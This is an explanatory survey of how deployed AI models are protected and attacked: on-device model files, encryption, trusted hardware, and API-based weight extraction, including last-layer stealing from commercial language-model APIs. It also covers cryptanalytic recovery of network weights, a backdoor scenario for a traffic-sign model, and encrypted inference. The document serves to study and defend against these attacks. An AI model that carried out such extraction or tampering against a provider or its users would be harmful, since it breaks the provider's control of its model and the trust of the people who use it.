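# Protecting deployed AI models against theft, tampering and fraudulent use, on devices and in transit

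## Where a deployed model is exposed and how it can be protected

A deployed AI model is one in use by people outside its developer's laboratory. The developer may ship the model's files to a phone, computer or appliance that runs the model itself (an on-device model). Otherwise, the developer keeps the files on a server, and customers send requests through an API, the interface that connects their programs to the model. Protecting a deployed model means stopping, or at least slowing, people who want to copy it (model extraction), alter it, use it without permission or read the data its users feed into it.

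### What a model consists of

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with other numbers fixed during training, called weights, and passes the result on. The network's structure is the number, type and order of its layers. Anyone who has the weights and the structure has the model and can run it without the developer knowing.

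Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some APIs return only the finished text, while others also return some of the probabilities, which gives an outsider more information about the model.

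### The life of a model on a phone

Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), a session for app developers, uses the example of a model that names flowers from photographs. After training such a model, the developer compresses it, usually by storing each weight less precisely, and converts it into a format that phone software can load. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), the resulting file contains the model's structure, its weights, the expected form of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as labels or a vocabulary. Anyone who copies an unprotected file therefore has the whole model. The file is also easy to find inside an app, because the common formats have recognisable names and markers.

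The developer can bundle the model file with the app or let the phone download it later. In Apple's scheme, phones periodically check for new versions and download them in the background, so a developer can replace a flower model with one that also recognizes roses without changing the app's code. An attacker who can access the delivery channel or the stored file can also swap the model, which changes what the app does. The usual defense is model signing, in which the developer attaches a digital signature to the files and the phone rejects any file that no longer matches its signature. This check only helps if the attacker cannot remove the code that performs it.

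A deployed model's file sits in storage, often in readable form. Sun and colleagues, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all. Apple offers encryption, which developers can turn on with one extra setting when they build the app, according to its *Encrypting a Model in Your App*. The first time the app loads the model, the operating system fetches a decryption key from Apple's servers and stores it securely. Later loads need no network. But relying on a key server can cause failures. In *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer describes models in a released app that suddenly stopped working because the server found no record of the key.

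Samsung's scheme adds a check on the app requesting the model. According to Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model*, the phone compares the app's name, developer key and version with a list of permitted apps. A small trusted program then derives the decryption key, and a system service decrypts the model and passes it to the chips that run it.

Encrypting the model file does not protect the weights while the model runs, because an ordinary processor needs them decrypted. They sit in memory with the user's input, such as a photograph, and the intermediate results of each layer. Anyone who can inspect that memory can copy all of it. Even without reading the memory, an attacker may learn something from a side channel, meaning information that leaks through timing, power use, radiation, memory access patterns or message size.

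Loading a model can also leave extra copies on the device. Apple announced Core AI, the successor to Core ML, in June 2026. The framework adapts each model to the phone's hardware and operating system at first load and caches the result, according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026). Apple says Core AI handles models of up to 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights), so the files at risk are no longer just small image classifiers. Huang and colleagues argue that protection has to cover every form the model takes on the device. That includes cached copies, which are easy to forget.

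An attacker can use a model without permission even if they can't extract its weights. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, the security consultant Pastuszak (2026) describes trying to decrypt someone else's encrypted Core ML model and failing because he could not get the key out of the phone. He then took control of the running app and successfully ran the model on inputs of his own choosing, without breaking the encryption. This is one person's account of one investigation, so it provides little evidence about how long the encryption would hold against a better-funded team.

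Altering a model can do more harm than copying it, and the victim is often the user. Huang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who extracts the model from an app that recognises traffic signs, plants a backdoor (a hidden response to a chosen trigger), puts the model back into the app and places the trigger on real signs. Attackers can also use a copied model to practise their attacks. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) examined SafetyCore, an Android component that classifies images on the phone, and concluded that an attacker who has its model can fairly easily make it ineffective.

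### The path of a request to a server

When the model stays on a server, the customer's program sends each request over an encrypted connection, along with an API key (in effect a long password tied to a paying account). The server decrypts the request, splits it into tokens, runs the model and returns the answer, often a few tokens at a time. The customer never receives the weights, but a thief who gets the API key can use the model at the customer's expense.

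An eavesdropper on the network sees ciphertext, along with the size and timing of each message. On the server, the request and the weights are readable while the model runs, unless special hardware prevents it. The server may belong to a cloud company that built neither the model nor the app.

A model's answers are exposed by design, because customers pay to receive them. A customer who collects enough answers can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Developers commonly and lawfully distil their own models, but distilling a rival's model against its terms is disputed, and some developers accuse competitors of organised campaigns to do so. Many models also write out their working before they answer, and providers often prefer to hide it, partly because it is such good training material. Because the model may need that working for the customer's next request, some providers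 return it as an encrypted reasoning block, which the customer's program stores and sends back without having the key to read it.

### Who the attackers are

It helps to sort attackers by what they control, because a defence that stops one may do nothing about another.

- A customer with only an API account chooses the questions and sees the answers. That sounds weak, but the customer can ask a great many questions.
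- The owner of the device controls its storage, memory and operating system, and has as much time as he likes. He can install the app on a machine built for taking software apart.
- Malicious software on someone else's device starts with much less, since the operating system normally keeps apps away from each other's data. It may be after the user's photographs or messages, or want to tamper with the model. In this case the device's owner and the model's developer are on the same side.
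- An observer of the network sees the size and timing of encrypted messages, and can block or delay them.
- The operator of the server has the hardware in his building and administrator's rights over it. He stands to a hosted model roughly as a phone's owner stands to an on-device one.

Huang and colleagues classify attackers by whether they manipulate the model's inputs, its files or its execution, and rate how realistic each attack is on phones. Manipulating inputs is the least practical, because users normally decide what their own cameras and keyboards record. Attacking the files is more practical, since anyone can install an app and examine it. Attacking execution is practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on someone else's. So when researchers extract a model from a phone's memory, they have usually shown what the phone's owner can do, and they need further evidence to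 claim that malware could do the same.

### Why the device owner is the hardest case

Encryption normally keeps a secret between a sender and a receiver from a third person, but an on-device model has to be hidden from the receiver. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, the writer and campaigner Doctorow (2004) made this point about digital rights management (DRM), the locks that publishers put on films and music: "the attacker is *also the recipient*". A film is useless to a buyer whose player cannot unscramble it, so the seller has to hand over the scrambled film, the method and the key. Similarly, a phone that runs an encrypted model must be able to decrypt it, even though the developer wants to hide the model from the phone's owner.

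People who work on software protection call this person a man-at-the-end attacker. In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) hold that current practical techniques cannot completely prevent such attacks, and that an attacker with enough time and resources will always succeed. Defenders can realistically aim to make the attack cost more than it earns. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) likewise describes obfuscation, remote attestation and anti-debugging measures as ways to delay and deter attackers.

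Doctorow argued that even this modest aim was hopeless, because it takes only one skilled person to break the lock and everybody else can then download the result. He was arguing against DRM, and his argument fits films unusually well because a copied film can be watched forever. A model that its developer replaces every month loses value while the attacker works, and a model that is useful only inside one app may not be worth the effort of stealing. De Sutter and colleagues add that defenders can make copies of a program differ, so that breaking one does not break them all. Doctorow's argument is much harder to dismiss for a large general-purpose model, because the weights run anywhere and one leaked copy is enough to supply everybody else.

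Hardware could protect the key by keeping it in a part of the chip that the device's owner cannot read. But the cryptographer Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "DRM"*, warned in November 2006 that keeping secrets inside a device that another person controls is very difficult, because that person can measure its timing, power and radiation. Such side channels therefore matter much more for a model on a device than for one on a server in a guarded building.

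### The main protections

Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a thief who takes a switched-off laptop with an encrypted disk cannot read them. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network, such as a card number sent to a web shop. Encryption in use, which protects data during computation, is much rarer. The laptop's files, for example, are readable again as soon as its owner logs in. Data can be protected in use either with homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers but is slow, or with special hardware.

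Obfuscation means rewriting a model or program so that it works as before but is harder to understand or copy. Many websites do a mild version of this when they shorten every meaningful name to a letter or two in the scripts they send to browsers. For models, a tool might rename layers, add useless ones, or scramble the weights and undo the scrambling during the computation. Huang and colleagues point out that this protection is limited because the disguised model must still compute the original function. Its pieces therefore have to come together at some point while it runs, and a patient observer can examine them then.

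A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Many phones check fingerprints in one, so a banking app receives only the result of the check and not the print. *Amulet* (2025) calls TEEs a mainstream way to protect on-device models, but they have little memory and often cannot use the fast chips that models need. Designers therefore often put only part of a model inside, and *Amulet* objects that this leaves the other layers unprotected. Confidential computing applies the same idea to servers, running the workload inside a TEE so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

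Attestation is a statement, signed with a key held in hardware, that lets a remote party check what device and software it is dealing with. A banking app that refuses to open on a modified phone may be relying on attestation. Huang and colleagues describe a system, Offline Model Guard, that combines attestation with encryption. The developer first checks an attestation from the phone's isolated environment, then sends the encrypted model, which only that environment can decrypt. The developer then trusts the chip's maker instead of the phone's owner, which is an improvement as long as the chip's key stays secret.

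When all this fails there is the watermark, a hidden, testable behaviour that lets an owner recognise a copy later. It prevents nothing.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical proofs give the broadest assurance because they cover even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But they hold only under stated assumptions, which real phones and servers may violate. De Sutter and colleagues judged in 2023 that the provable forms of obfuscation were far from ready for general use.

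Surveys of shipped apps show what developers do in practice, but each covers only one store at one date. Researchers may extract a file that is not a working model, and a model they fail to extract may still be unsafe.

A laboratory attack shows what is possible on the equipment the researchers chose. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a study of more than 200,000 Android apps, extraction through memory and side channels worked on test systems but often failed on real apps. Laboratory defences deserve more suspicion, because those reported to work have mostly been tested against attacks designed before they existed. Of the 571 papers on software protection that De Sutter and colleagues reviewed, only 7 both proposed a new technique and tested how an adversary might respond to it.

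Tests of live services cover the real product, but only from outside, and the provider can change it the next day. Case reports are the only evidence that thieves actually use these attacks. The reports usually come from the victim or from a company selling protection, and they don't include undetected thefts.

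## Theory: how much of a model its answers reveal

An API keeps the weights on the server, but every answer depends on them and so reveals a little about them. Cryptographers have shown that the answers of some small models are enough to determine every weight. For large language models, the published results show how to recover little more than the last layer.

### Solving for the weights of a simple model

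Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability. With d inputs:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b)))

An attacker can undo the last step, because taking a logarithm gives back the total:

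ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The attacker chose the inputs and the API returned p, so only the d weights and the bias are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation in these d+1 unknowns, so the attacker needs at least d+1 queries, and d+1 are enough if the equations are independent.

Take a lender whose model scores applicants on two inputs, income and savings, in some convenient units. The attacker asks about three invented applicants.

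| Income | Savings | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The applicant with no income or savings has a total of −1, which is the bias. Adding one unit of income raises the total from −1 to 1, so the weight on income is 2. Adding one unit of savings instead raises it from −1 to −0.5, so the weight on savings is 0.5. The attacker can now score anyone without asking the lender. An applicant with income 2 and savings 3 has a total of 4 + 1.5 − 1 = 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 98.9%.

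Tramèr and colleagues extracted a series of such models, trained on public data, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices at the time, that would have cost less than ten cents. The amount of training data does not affect how quickly a model can be extracted. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. Extracting one took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

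A copy can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. In one experiment, researchers copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the original model's training data. Without the copy, this would have taken about 800,000 queries.

One defence is to return only the yes or no, without the probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but could still make copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

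Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear. The attacker has to search for weights that fit the model's answers, and may find a set that fits well but not perfectly. For a network with 20 neurons (the units that make up a layer) and 2,225 unknowns, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs. With 11,125 queries, agreement rose to 99.96%.

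### Three degrees of copying

Whether 99.96% agreement counts as having the model depends on what the thief wants it for. *SNIFF* (2020) restates three definitions from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019):

- A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. This is what exact recovery means in practice.
- Fidelity measures how often the copy agrees with the original on some stated collection of inputs, such as photographs of traffic signs.
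- Task accuracy measures how often the copy gets the right answer, whatever the original would have answered.

A copy's accuracy and its fidelity to the original can differ. If the original labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly and the copy labels 95 correctly, the copy is more accurate, but it disagrees with the original on at least five photographs. That copy would suit someone who wants to sell a rival service, but someone who wants to practise attacks on the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

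Even a functionally equivalent copy may not have the same weights as the original. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, as does doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron (a common type, described below) and halving those out of it. No query can detect these changes, and a thief has no reason to care about them.

There is a trade-off between how large a model can be copied and how exact the copy is. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* used a model's answers to train a copy, which worked against a model with several million weights trained on a billion images. But training never reproduces a network exactly, because even small variations in the order of a graphics chip's arithmetic change the result. Solving directly for the weights gave a copy that agreed with the original on 100% of the test samples, but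 only for much smaller networks. Companies that distil a rival's model want its skill, so they don't need an exact copy.

### What the kinks in a ReLU network reveal

Exact recovery has advanced most for networks whose neurons use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these neurons is piecewise linear. Its graph looks like a folded sheet of paper, flat except for creases where a neuron's total crosses zero.

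The attacker looks for those creases. Imagine a neuron that computes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 4), with a next layer that multiplies the result by 3. At the input (1.5, 1) the neuron's total is exactly zero, so the network has a crease there. An attacker who finds it can compare the slope of the output on either side. The slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by 3 in the x₂ direction. Every other neuron contributes the same slope on both sides, so the others cancel out. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 1, and because the total is zero at (1.5, 1), the bias on that scale must be −4. The overall scale doesn't matter, since the next layer can make up for it.

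The kink does not reveal the neuron's sign. If the slope rises by 6, the neuron may have switched on and begun to add 6, or switched off and stopped subtracting 6. The attacker must know which to calculate what the next layer receives.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this principle to build a complete attack. It recovers the first layer, calculates that layer's output, treats it as the input to a smaller network and starts again. The method resembles a standard way of attacking ciphers, in which the analyst compares the outputs for two inputs that differ only slightly. They extracted a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters (weights and biases together) in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. A deeper network with 4,020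 parameters took about 370,000 queries. Rounding errors grew from layer to layer. An error of a millionth in the first layer became a ten-thousandth in the second and could prevent recovery of the third, so they added a step that made each layer more precise before moving on.

Finding the signs limited this attack to small networks. In the general case the attacker had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ of them, far more than any computer could check. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) avoid this search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They nudge the input in a direction that moves one neuron much more than its neighbours. If the neuron is on, the nudge reaches the output, and if it is off, the ReLU blocks it. One nudge can mislead, so they repeat the test at 200 points for each neuron. The work grows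 as a fixed power of the number of neurons, which is what "polynomial time" means, instead of doubling with each extra neuron.

The demonstration used an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. Finding all the signs took about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, not counting the work of recovering the weights themselves. Plain networks of this type are not very good at images, and this one classified only 52% of test images correctly, when the best model of the time reached 99.5%.

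### When only the label comes back

All the ReLU attacks so far need numerical outputs. A service that returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car", gives an attacker no slope to measure, and until recently this seemed a strong defence. An earlier attempt by Chen and colleagues, published in 2024, worked only on networks with up to four neurons.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, got round the problem by studying the boundary between "dog" and "car". In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it meets a crease. An attacker can therefore find a point where a neuron switches on or off by following the boundary until it bends, using only the model's labels. The researchers applied this method to a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. Recovering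 the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours.

The experiments demonstrated the parts of the attack, not a complete theft. The timings leave out sorting the bends by neuron, which would take weeks if done naively. At each layer, the experiments assumed that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. To save time, they also calculated slopes from the network's own formulas, which a real attacker would not have.

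*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) raises a more basic objection. Some neurons are on for practically every input. Because they almost never switch, they leave no bend for the attacker to find, yet their weights still affect every later layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no such neurons in their trained networks and expected them to do little harm to the attack, since the next layer would absorb their effect. Ito and colleagues did find them in their own trained networks, and showed that the number of queries needed to catch one switching can grow exponentially with the network's depth. A single such neuron can stop the attack when the model returns only labels.

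They also proposed a way around it, which is to infer the missing weights from bends that belong to the next layer. The copy is not exact, but it gives the same outputs unless one of these neurons changes state, which is extremely rare. That would be good enough for most thieves. The claim that label-only extraction always takes polynomial time looks too strong, but hiding the scores is still not a safe defence.

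The work has since spread to other designs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers a variant of ReLU that scales negative totals down instead of replacing them with zero, and finds that the effort required stays polynomial when the API returns only the top few scores. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) offers faster ways to sort the bends, the step that the 2024 timings left out. It also lists attacks from 2026 on convolutional networks, a standard design for images that applies the same small filter all over a picture. Label-only extraction remained an open problem for convolutional networks that use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch.

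*Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to recover all signs exactly from labels alone in polynomial time. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses the complete attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require the attacker to know the network's structure in advance.

### The last layer of a language model

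Language models are far too large and complicated for these methods. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from the output end and targets only the last layer.

Before that layer, the model has reduced the text to a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary and uses that row to turn the hidden state into a logit for the token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. In the LLaMA family of open models, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the widths run from 4,096 to 8,192.

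For example, suppose a toy model with five tokens and a hidden width of two has the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1) for three prompts.

| Token | Last-layer weights | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the logits. The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1, and those for any further prompt would also be a mixture of the same two columns. Five logits could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two because the model computes all five from two hidden numbers.

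The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has. If W is the last layer's weight matrix and the columns of H are the hidden states, the collected logits form the matrix Q = W·H, whose rank cannot exceed the hidden width. With enough varied prompts, the rank normally equals the width. The attacker therefore collects logits until new ones stop increasing the rank, and takes that rank as the hidden width.

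Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the contributions drop sharply after about 2,048 directions, which is the model's width. On GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the official width of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

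The same data reveals the last layer itself, up to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, the logits for prompts 1 and 2 give token A the pair (1, 3), token B the pair (2, 1), and so on. These pairs are the true weights multiplied by a two-by-two change-of-coordinates matrix, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit, but several returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of logits by pushing different tokens into the top five over many queries. They tried this on five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission.

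| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5 models. But *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) soon reported the same weakness, found independently, and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000. The paper also pointed out that customers could use the weakness to check whether a provider had changed a model without telling them.

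The stolen layer is a small part of the model. In the version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights, the last layer has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights, which is less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer beneath it, and no immediate practical harm from losing the last one. But the layer's width is a clue to the size of the whole model, which providers had made some effort to hide.

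OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, along the lines the paper suggested, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One suggestion was to forbid using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Another was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would stop the attack but remove a feature that some customers need. Hiding the log-probabilities alone is not enough, because an attacker who can still set logit bias can recover logits by watching which token comes out, at 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25.

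Carlini and colleagues also showed that an attacker could in principle recover the last layer more precisely. Language models rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, which places all hidden states on a sphere and all logits on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Fitting the ellipsoid narrows the unknown change of coordinates to a rotation or reflection, though they had no efficient algorithm for this. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) builds on that refinement and looks one layer deeper, where the shape of the recovered hidden states can reveal a narrow layer underneath. This exposes part of the model's structure but falls far short of recovering the deeper weights.

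### How far the results reach

The attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020 assumes that the attacker knows the network's structure, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output at 64-bit precision. It also assumes that every neuron uses ReLU and that the attacker can make millions of queries without being blocked. Nearly all of these assumptions fail for a modern language model. Its input is text, which an attacker can't change in tiny steps to see how the output changes. It uses smooth functions, which have no kinks, and components such as attention, which lets each token draw on the others. Its outputs have limited precision. It is also far larger. The largest network in the ReLU experiments above had about 1.25 million parameters, while Apple's Core AI handles models on personal devices with up to 56,000 times as many.

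Some of these gaps may close. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* cites work by Asselineau and colleagues that extends extraction to networks with non-linear activations. Low precision may not offer much protection either. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) cites a paper by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja titled *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. Text is the harder problem. In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed text inputs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, as open problems. The whole-network attacks of 2025 and 2026 described above still target fully connected and convolutional networks.

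Imitating a model through distillation requires none of these assumptions, which is why Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing exact weights adds much to the danger that distillation already poses.

The 2020 attack's assumptions fit a phone better than a server. A phone's owner can run an on-device model for free, as often as he likes, and may be able to read its output at full precision. The attack doesn't require looking inside the model, so it applies equally to an encrypted or obfuscated one, as long as the attacker can feed it inputs and read the results. Pastuszak did both with an encrypted Core ML model without obtaining the key. An attacker could therefore recover the weights of a small, plain classifier on a phone from its answers, even if its encryption held. The experiments used research networks, not models from real apps, so how often this would work in practice is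 unknown.

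## Theory: what encryption and obfuscation can hide

The extraction attacks described above use only a model's inputs and outputs, but the owner of a phone that runs the model also has the program. No general method can, even in principle, scramble a program so well that having it gives no advantage over querying it through an API. Cryptography does let a computer process data without reading them, but for language models this is still thousands of times slower than ordinary computation.

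### Why no obfuscator can hide every program

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; full version of a 2001 paper) describes an obfuscator as a kind of compiler that turns a program into a new one that does the same job but is unintelligible. On the strictest reading of "unintelligible", the new program is a virtual black box, which means that whatever someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also have worked out by running the program on inputs of their choice.

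To prove that no obfuscator achieves this for every program, it is enough to find programs that always give something away. The proof starts with a pair:

- The first program contains two long random numbers, a password and a reply. It outputs the reply when someone enters the password, and zero otherwise.
- The second program contains the same two numbers, but its input is another program. It runs that program on the password and outputs 1 if the result is the reply, and zero otherwise.

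Someone who can only send queries will never guess the password, so the first program outputs zero whatever they try. The second does too, because they cannot write a program that gives the right reply to a password they don't know. They therefore cannot tell the first program from one that always outputs zero.

Someone who holds the code can feed the first program to the second, which outputs 1. This works even if the code is scrambled, because the scrambled version must still give the right reply to the password. The holder thus learns something that no realistic number of queries would reveal. Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one that the holder can, in effect, run on itself. Programs with a fixed input size need a more elaborate construction.

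These programs are contrived, and the theorem does not show that an image classifier or a language model behaves like them. It also does not rule out obfuscating particular classes of program. For example, a password checker can store a hash (a scrambled value computed from the password) instead of the password. Under suitable assumptions about the hash, reading the code is then no more useful than guessing passwords.

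The theorem also does not rule out a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. This requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For a neural network, this would hide details such as the order of the neurons in a layer, which are no use to a thief. One obfuscator that meets the definition, though far too slow to use, outputs the smallest program with the same behaviour. Applied to a model, it could give a thief a working copy that is smaller than the original.

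Indistinguishability obfuscation is in one sense the best available, because it hides anything that any obfuscator could hide in a program of the same size. For a given model, that may be a lot or very little. De Sutter and colleagues judged that provable obfuscation, which includes this kind, was far from ready for general use.

Even if a model were a perfect black box, its holder could still run it without paying, or learn its function from its answers, as with the lender's model above.

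### Computing on data that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption hides the data instead of the program. The customer encrypts a prompt and sends it to the server, which computes on the encrypted numbers without the key. The result is also encrypted, and only the customer can read it.

Much of the current work on language models uses an encryption scheme called CKKS. Each CKKS ciphertext holds a long list of numbers. The server can add two lists, multiply them entry by entry or rotate the entries, and the results are very close to exact. But each multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications in a row before the server must refresh the ciphertext through a computationally heavy step called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of about 19 milliseconds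 for one bootstrap on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip.

A language model also needs exponentials, square roots and division, which CKKS cannot compute directly. Designers usually approximate them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. But a polynomial is accurate only over the range of inputs its designer planned for. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, measured the ranges on sample text and widened them by a factor of 1.2. They acknowledge that calibrating on samples can't guarantee every real input will stay within range.

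*ROSETTA* avoids some of this by switching to a second encryption scheme that can look up a function's value in a table. An earlier system, PEGASUS, did this for every non-linear step with a single small table, which more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *ROSETTA* uses larger tables, and only for the steps that benefit, and raised perplexity by 1.4% on average.

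### Splitting data between parties

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into shares and gives one share to each party. Suppose a lender's score is 2 × income + savings, and an applicant with income 3 and savings 5 wants a score without revealing either number. Two servers compute the score, with all arithmetic done modulo 20 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 20).

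The applicant picks a random number from 0 to 19, say 15, as server A's share of the income. Server B gets 8, because 15 + 8 = 23, which leaves 3 after subtracting 20. The applicant splits the savings into 9 and 16 in the same way. Each server applies the formula to its own shares.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Savings | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 × income + savings | 19 | 12 | 11 |

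The applicant adds the two results and gets 11, the correct score. Server A received only 15 and 9, which any other applicant would have been equally likely to send. The servers did not have to communicate with each other.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. If the formula needed income × savings, the correct answer would be 15. Server A can multiply its own shares (15 × 9 = 135, or 15 modulo 20) and server B can do the same (8 × 16 = 128, or 8 modulo 20), but these results add up to 3 modulo 20. The missing 12 comes from multiplying A's share of one number by B's share of the other, and neither server may see the other's shares.

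The usual solution needs two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance and split into shares. Say these are 7, 4 and 28, which is 8 modulo 20. The servers combine their shares to reveal only the differences between the secrets and the random numbers: 3 − 7, which is 16 modulo 20, and 5 − 4 = 1. These reveal nothing about the applicant because neither server knows the 7 or the 4. The servers can then calculate the product as

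8 + 16 × 4 + 1 × 7 + 16 × 1 = 95, or 15 modulo 20.

Each server computes its share of this sum from its shares of 8, 4 and 7. The multiplication therefore requires one exchange of messages and a set of random numbers that the servers can use only once.

Non-linear steps take more work. A ReLU neuron's output depends on whether its total is positive, which a single share doesn't reveal, so the servers compare the hidden numbers in several steps and exchange messages as they do. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, requires exponentials and a division. A language model repeats such steps in every layer for every token.

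In the example, both servers knew the weights 2 and 1. To hide those too, the lender would have to split them into shares, and multiplying a weight by an input would then also require communication. In many systems, the customer and the model's owner act as the two parties, and some use homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums and shares for the non-linear steps.

### What it costs to run a language model

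Until recently, most homomorphic systems only processed the prompt and did not generate the answer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) made generation faster by keeping encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens, so the server does not recompute them. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) went further and let the server choose each token without decrypting it.

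| Source | Model | Hardware | Stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 128-token prompt | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 128-token prompt | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | eight H100s | 128-token prompt | 25.3 s |
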